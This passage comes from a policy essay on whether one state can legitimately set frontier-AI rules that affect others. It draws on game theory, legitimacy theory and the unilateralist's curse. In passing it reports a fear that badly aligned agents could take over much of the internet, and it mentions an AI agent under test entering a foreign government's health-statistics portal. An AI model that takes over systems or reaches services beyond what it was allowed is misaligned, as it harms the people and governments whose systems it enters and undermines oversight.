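| Built-in handover | No | No | Yes | Yes, as a promise |
| Result | Binding limits in 1987 | Binding rule in 1992 | Weaker scheme in 2016 | Deal in 2021, replacement for the taxes not in force |

Market power mattered most where other countries could not retaliate. The United States moved first in both clear successes and led the resistance in both disappointments. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of American power from that of the rules themselves. The EU's tanker ban suggests that the rules matter too, since the EU succeeded when it regulated ships in its own ports and retreated when it charged for emissions over other continents.

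All four cases had a forum, so having one is not enough. The IMO was especially useful because its technical rules take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, whereas national parliaments had to ratify the tax treaty. Industry support helped only when companies would accept a rule close to the first mover's. Airlines wanted a single worldwide scheme partly to escape the EU's.

A built-in handover is a clause or promise to replace the national rule with an international one once that exists. The EU's aviation law offered to exempt incoming flights from countries with equivalent measures, and France promised to repeal its digital tax when the OECD plan took effect. Neither prevented retaliation. The two American laws contained no such clause, and agreements followed anyway. A handover can help governments agree to a truce, as it did over digital taxes in 2021, but it gives them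 little reason to accept a rule they dislike.

The games help explain the pattern. An international limit on CFCs protected both Americans and Europeans, and the trade ban removed most of the gain from staying out. But a digital tax moves revenue from one government to another, and a first move cannot reassure a government that would lose from the agreement itself.

### Which game do the leaders of 2026 assume?

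Demis Hassabis wants government and industry to jointly run a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Economist. His forecast that other countries would join an American system assumes something close to an assurance game, in which countries are willing to follow once someone leads. The forecast is plausible for countries that depend on American models, much as shipowners depended on American ports. China has its own models, so it would lose much less by staying out.

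Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a three-stage plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The stages need not follow strictly in that order.

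Amodei assumes a different game at each level. Among companies he expects an assurance game, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some support. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators too, and the White House accord on outside auditors followed 17 days after the first essay. However, these steps barely reduce a company's lead, so they do not show that rivals would also slow down.

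Amodei assumes that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes an American slowdown while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate limits. Like Hoel, he thinks a country should not give up its bargaining position before the talks.

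Amodei's own timeline makes this strategy risky. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet, years before the larger lead would bring China into negotiations. He would start sooner with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also proposed this ban to the Security Council in September. Such a ban fits the assurance game better because neither government gains much from helping terrorists make a pathogen.

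President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article. On this view, the United States and China are in at least a prisoner's dilemma. Taken literally, his statement implies a worse situation, because if only one country can win, the two have no shared gain to negotiate over. But his government's agreement with China on an incident channel suggests he sees some common interest in avoiding accidents, at least where the United States gives up none of its lead.

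Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for pacing frontier AI models in her annual address on 16 September. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She seems to assume an assurance game, at least among these partners. In Brandt's model, a first move persuades others because the state making it gives something up. Her call is therefore a weak signal, since the leading developers are elsewhere and Europe would give up little by slowing down.

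The AI Act matters more than the speech because companies must spend money to comply with it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposes has been law in the EU since August 2025, although Amodei's September essay never mentions Europe. But the Act covers only part of his plan, since it does not put evaluators inside companies or limit the pace of progress.

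China's public position also resembles an assurance game. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and the Chinese delegation asked the Security Council for limits and close cooperation. But the state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". A newspaper's attack is not official policy, but the suspicion is understandable. If the United States asks China to accept limits while trying to widen its own lead, Chinese officials may conclude that they are being offered the payoff of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

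### What kind of first move could help on AI?

A rule that requires safety tests is much like the double-hull rule for oil tankers. It makes the product more expensive without banning it, and a developer that has tested a model once can sell it in many countries. Altman asked the Security Council for common standards on measuring capabilities and risks, so at least one leading company wants a single rule.

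A limit on training is closer to a ban on CFC coolants before anyone had found a replacement. No cheap substitute offers the abilities of a larger model, and a country that ignored the limit might gain a military or commercial lead. A government that adopted such a limit alone would face Hoel's problem in full. It could instead pass the law but delay its start until the other side had adopted a matching limit, which would show that it was serious without restricting its own developers first. Both sides would still need a way to check compliance, and Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because this would be so difficult.

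AI also has no equivalent of the IMO. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue can't make rules, and that governments can review their mandates only in 2027 or 2028. Member states can still put a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UN to focus on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

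Incident reporting is a promising place for one state to start. A government could require its developers to report serious incidents and offer to exchange the reports with any country that does the same. It would lose little if no country accepted, because its own officials would still have the reports. The June order against Anthropic was a much less useful precedent because it had no published standard that another country could copy and offered foreign governments nothing in return.

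## Is it legitimate for one state to set rules that affect everyone?

People abroad may object that nobody consulted them about a national rule, even if the rule is lawful and leads to a treaty. Their complaint is about legitimacy. A rule is legal if it breaks no law that binds the state, and legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they dislike it.

A law can be legitimate without being clearly legal. In 1970 Canada claimed the power to regulate all shipping up to 100 nautical miles off its Arctic coast, to prevent pollution in waters that the United States regarded as high seas. At the same time, according to O'Brien and Chapelli in *The Law of the Sea in the "Canadian" Arctic*, it amended its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to keep disputes over the law out of court, which suggests that it was not confident of its legal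 position. The United States objected that other countries would follow with their own claims, some of them unreasonable. But governments later added a "Canadian clause" to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that lets coastal states make pollution rules for ships in ice-covered waters. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was closer to the opposite case, because little in general international law forbade it but foreign users had few reasons to accept it.

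People accept rules because of how a government made them or because of what the rules achieve. Political scientists call the first *input legitimacy* and the second *output legitimacy*. Voters put up with a tax they opposed because they had a say in choosing the government. They also put up with interest rates that no voter chose, as long as the central bank keeps inflation low. One state's AI rule will rarely have much input legitimacy abroad, so its legitimacy there depends heavily on its results. But nobody knows the results when the rule takes effect, and until they are known, foreigners can judge only the government's reasons and procedure.

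### Sovereign equality and consent

The UN Charter treats its members as equal sovereigns, and one state normally cannot bind another without its consent. But if a Californian developer tests all its models the way the EU requires, people in Indonesia use models shaped by rules their country never accepted.

One reply is that requiring consent makes some shared problems very hard to solve. A stable climate and a world in which nobody can use AI to start an epidemic are both *global public goods*, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they helped provide them. Each government is tempted to leave the effort to others, and if every government must also consent, the least willing one sets the level of protection. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2017) describes how critics have attacked the consent principle for hindering more effective action, and how states increasingly work around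 it.

This explains why governments bypass consent, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to. In *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, Benvenisti and Downs call Krisch's article "primarily descriptive" and note that it also expresses concern about more hierarchical forms of government.

Sovereign equality also protects the state that regulates. Kumm (2016) argues that states should have the initial authority to decide what counts as a problem and how to respond to it, unless there are good reasons for international law to step in. If South Korea needed American permission to set conditions for its own market, it would not be America's equal. The consent objection is therefore strong when a rule covers conduct that has no link with the regulating state, but much weaker when the rule sets a condition for selling there. Even then the objection has some force, because a small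 exporter that would go bankrupt without European customers has little real choice.

In *What's So Bad about Unilateral Action to Protect the Environment?* (European Journal of International Law, 2000), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky says he understands the preference for joint action, but argues that effective joint action is often impossible, so the real alternative to one state acting is that nobody acts. He would judge each measure, and each failure to act, by whether it advances the desired ends. A UN convention on AI could hardly bind its first parties before late 2030. Critics of a national rule adopted in 2027 should therefore compare it with more than three years without any such rule, as well as with the treaty they would prefer.

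Dialogue Earth's *Copenhagen what's it worth*, a commentary on climate talks, points out a weakness in this kind of argument. If short-term interests prevent a treaty, they will also hold back national action, which has a smaller payoff. The US federal government fits this description on frontier AI, since it rejects global rules and has kept its own arrangements mostly voluntary. Bodansky's argument therefore helps only a government willing to enforce the rule it adopts.

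### People abroad who had no vote

Even if foreign governments have no right to a veto, their citizens may deserve some consideration. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that sovereignty was once like owning a large estate far from the neighbours, but is now more like owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families, none of whom can move out.

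Benvenisti's *AJIL Symposium* (2013), a summary of his theory, gives three reasons why a state has a duty to people outside it. First, a people cannot run its own life if decisions made elsewhere shape it. Second, governments must recognise the equal moral worth of all individuals, so they must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so each state must justify keeping others out of its part.

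He derives a few minimum duties from these grounds. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give them a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them where it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. It owes all this whether or not other states do the same, but it doesn't have to give foreigners a vote and may still put its own citizens first.

Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) suggests a practical way to carry out the duty. American agencies already have to write environmental impact statements for many decisions, and they could study the effects on foreigners in a similar way, though the writer initially thought this would not happen in the United States. For an AI restriction, such a statement could list the countries and essential services that depend on the model and estimate how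 long they would be without it.

International law only partly supports such duties. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion supports his theory, because the court used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in discussing fairness between generations. But the opinion does not give a Dutch user of an American model the right to a hearing. Trade law is more developed. Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017), in *The Law of Strangers*, find that regard for outsiders has played a significant role in WTO disputes since 1995. In *Shrimp-Turtle*, for example, the United States lost partly because it had not given foreign countries a proper hearing.

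It is hard to decide who should get a hearing about a frontier model. Benvenisti cites two answers in his notes. The political philosopher Robert Goodin would include everyone a decision might affect, which for frontier AI could mean nearly everyone alive. Nancy Fraser would include only those subject to the rules. Her test covers a foreign developer but could leave out a patient whose hospital loses its software. In practice, a regulator could hear foreign governments and organisations that represent users.

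States that allow risky development also affect foreigners without their consent. Australians had no vote on the American policies that allowed OpenAI to test an agent that entered the Australian government's health-statistics portal. Anyone who thinks a restriction needs the approval of everyone it affects needs to explain why that test did not. One possible answer is that a cut-off certainly deprives people of something, whereas most tests harm nobody. That is a good reason to compare the likely size of the two harms, but not to ignore the harm from allowing risky development.

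### Protection for home companies

Governments can use safety as an excuse to help local companies. They might require a test only for foreign models, or set a computation threshold just above what was used to train the largest domestic model. They can also restrict exports to keep the best models for firms at home.

It is more useful to examine how a restriction works than why a government adopted it, because motives are hard to prove and often mixed. A minister may fear a foreign model and also be pleased that a local rival gains from its absence. If the government tests its own companies too, accepts equally good foreign tests and lifts the restriction once the danger has passed, local companies gain little from it. A country with no frontier developer has no company to favour today, but it could still be using the restriction to protect an industry it hopes to build.

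### Rule by the powerful

Developing countries can object that unilateral rules let a few powerful countries decide for everyone else, and they can cite Principle 12 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. It calls on states to avoid unilateral action on environmental challenges outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and to base measures on global environmental problems on international consensus "as far as possible". The declaration is not binding and does not mention AI, but the same concern applies to national AI rules that affect other countries.

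Claims to act for humanity also have an ugly history. Colonial powers described their rule as a trust for the benefit of the people they had conquered. Benvenisti acknowledges that governments have used such language to hide illegitimate intervention, but replies that the duties he proposes limit what powerful states may do and give them no right to intervene elsewhere. But no court can make the United States or China respect those limits, so the countries that most need this protection would depend on the goodwill of powerful states.

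Waiting for a treaty wouldn't remove the inequality between states either. Five countries have a veto in the Security Council. While there are no common rules, the developers' home governments decide by default what everyone else is exposed to. Developing countries can also lose influence in negotiations because, as Benvenisti notes, their preferences vary more than those of rich countries, which makes them easier to divide. In AI talks, for example, a leading power could offer a few of them early access to its models in return for their votes.

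This reply shows that inaction is no fairer, but it doesn't give Guatemala a reason to accept rules written in Brussels. It is the weakest of the replies to the objections. Rich countries could reduce the unfairness by giving small exporters more time to comply and paying for experts from poorer countries to help write the technical standards.

### Harm to the talks

A government that has already passed a law tends to defend it in negotiations, as both sides did at first over CFC sprays. But the American tanker law soon led to a common rule, so the record does not show that acting first generally harms or helps negotiations.

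Bodansky separates measures that promote purely national policies from those that promote an international norm, and argues that some unilateral action can help bring about wider agreement. Canada's Arctic law did so by leading to a clause that gave other coastal states with icy waters the same power. A published safety test could have a similar effect because other governments could adopt or improve it, whereas a private letter to one company would give them little to use.

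### The unilateralist's curse

Even a government with no selfish motive can misjudge a danger, and the chance that some government will do so rises with the number able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate this with a plan to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Any of the 20 most technologically advanced nations could do it. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which changes the climate for the whole world.

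Suppose an action would be a mistake, and each of *n* states wrongly judges it warranted with probability *p*. Each then gets the decision right with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them get it right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each state has a 10% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.1), the mistake happens in 41% of cases with five states (1 − 0.9⁵) and in 88% with 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

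Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each party becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel this effect. Parties can share their information and reasoning, follow a group decision even if they disagree, or discount their own estimates, as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. In one worked example of discounting, both the true value of the action and the errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. If only one party is able to act, it should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two parties are able to act, and to 1 when four are.

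The formula depends heavily on the errors being independent. If 20 governments all rely on the same scientific report, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake stays at 10%. If they form four blocs that each follow one assessment, the chance is 34%. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, which is an optimistic assumption for governments competing over AI.

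The curse works in reverse when each party can block an action. If each permanent member of the Security Council had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good resolution harmful, at least one would veto it in 41% of cases. If 20 states all had to agree, with the same chance of error, a good proposal would fail in 88% of cases. The calculation is therefore a reason not to wait until everyone consents, as well as a reason for a state not to act alone.

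*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done much good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. They suggest that other pressures may have discouraged dissent too much in the past, so the curse could have brought independent action closer to the right level.

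In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions usually keep the curse under control. International negotiations, for example, make governments share their information and estimates. He expects the curse to matter most for very unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. How far the curse applies to a national measure depends on what the measure does.

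The unilateralist's curse is weak for a reversible domestic rule. A needless safety test in one country leaves other countries free to do without it, whereas a government that changes the climate by mistake changes it for everybody. If 20 governments each have a 10% chance of adopting the test by mistake, two will do so on average, and they can repeal it when they see that the other 18 manage well without it. The exception is a very large market, because developers may apply its mistaken rule worldwide.

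A *cut-off of foreign users* affects people everywhere, but few governments can order one. If only the developer's home state can switch off a model worldwide, *n* is 1 and the chance of a mistake stays at 10%. Foreign users then have more reason to worry about that government's judgement and motives than about the unilateralist's curse. Access can be restored, as it was for Fable 5 after 18 days, but some losses from the interruption may be permanent.

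The release of a dangerous model fits the theory much better. Nobody can recall published weights, so one mistaken release is enough. Developers also earn money and prestige from releases, which may make them more likely to err than the well-meaning parties in the theory. If 20 developers could each release such a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging the danger and releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 88%.

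How much national restrictions can reduce this risk depends on where the developers are. A state that stops one of the 20 lowers the figure only to 86%, while a state that stops ten lowers it to 65%. The curse therefore gives the United States and China a much stronger reason to control releases than it gives the Netherlands.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier draft (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggests deferring to existing laws, customs and other institutions if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. This advice is clearer for developers than for states, because a developer can defer to its national regulator, while no international body has the authority to decide whether a frontier model is safe.

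### Conditions for a legitimate national rule

People who think only consent can justify a rule will not accept one that a foreign government makes alone, and those who look only at results may see any procedure as a waste of time. But most of the writers cited above could probably accept a national rule that met seven conditions.

The government should give *public reasons*, because foreigners can't judge the rule by its results until those are known. It can show secret evidence to an independent reviewer. *Equal treatment of home firms* makes the rule much less useful as a trade barrier. *A serious offer to negotiate* shows respect for other states without giving them a veto, and the talks may also reveal a mistake in the rule. *A hearing for those affected* gives them the voice Benvenisti demands, and people who depend on a model may know about harms that officials have missed.

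*Proportionality* means that the rule restricts no more than its aim requires, which limits what foreigners lose. *Recognition of equivalent foreign rules* respects other governments' choices and spares developers from repeating the same test in every country. *A sunset clause* ends the rule on a set date unless the government renews it, so a mistake doesn't last just because nobody corrects it.

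Better information can also weaken the curse. If hearings and talks cut each state's chance of error from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 states would act wrongly would fall from 88% to 64%.

In an emergency, a government can act first and meet most of these conditions afterwards. It could publish its reasons within a day and hold hearings within a week or two. The fewer of the conditions it meets before acting, the sooner the measure should expire.

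| Condition | EU AI Act | June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Met, in published drafts and a long preamble | Not met; a private letter gave no details |
| Equal treatment of home firms | Met on paper; same duties for European and foreign providers | No favour to the developer, but the order divided users by nationality |
| Serious offer to negotiate | Mostly met, in treaty talks and at the WTO | None reported |
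| Hearing for those affected | Partly met; little voice for users outside Europe | Not met for foreign users; disputed for the company |
| Proportionality | Mostly met; heavier duties for riskier models | Doubtful, since a narrower measure was available |
| Recognition of equivalent foreign rules | Mostly not met for frontier models | No sign that British safety testing counted |
| Sunset clause | Not met; only periodic reviews | No known end date, though it lasted 18 days |

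The AI Act meets most of the conditions at least in part. The European Commission held a public consultation before proposing it, and the EU later answered Chinese objections in a WTO committee. But the EU gives developers no general credit for reporting to California, even where the two sets of duties overlap. It could accept Californian documents and British test results whenever they give the same assurance.

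A sunset clause for the whole Act would be excessive, because companies planning a product need to know which rules will apply to it. It would suit the computation threshold better, because the threshold may soon be a poor indicator of which models are dangerous. Legislators could have the threshold expire every few years unless the Commission justified it again.

The June suspension fails most of the tests. The best argument for it is that there was an emergency, it ended quickly and Anthropic improved its safeguards. But the emergency explains only the first hours. American officials could have published a one-page explanation the next day, and within a week they could have heard from Anthropic, the British testers and the governments whose citizens had lost access. They could also have set the order to expire after 14 days unless renewed with new evidence.
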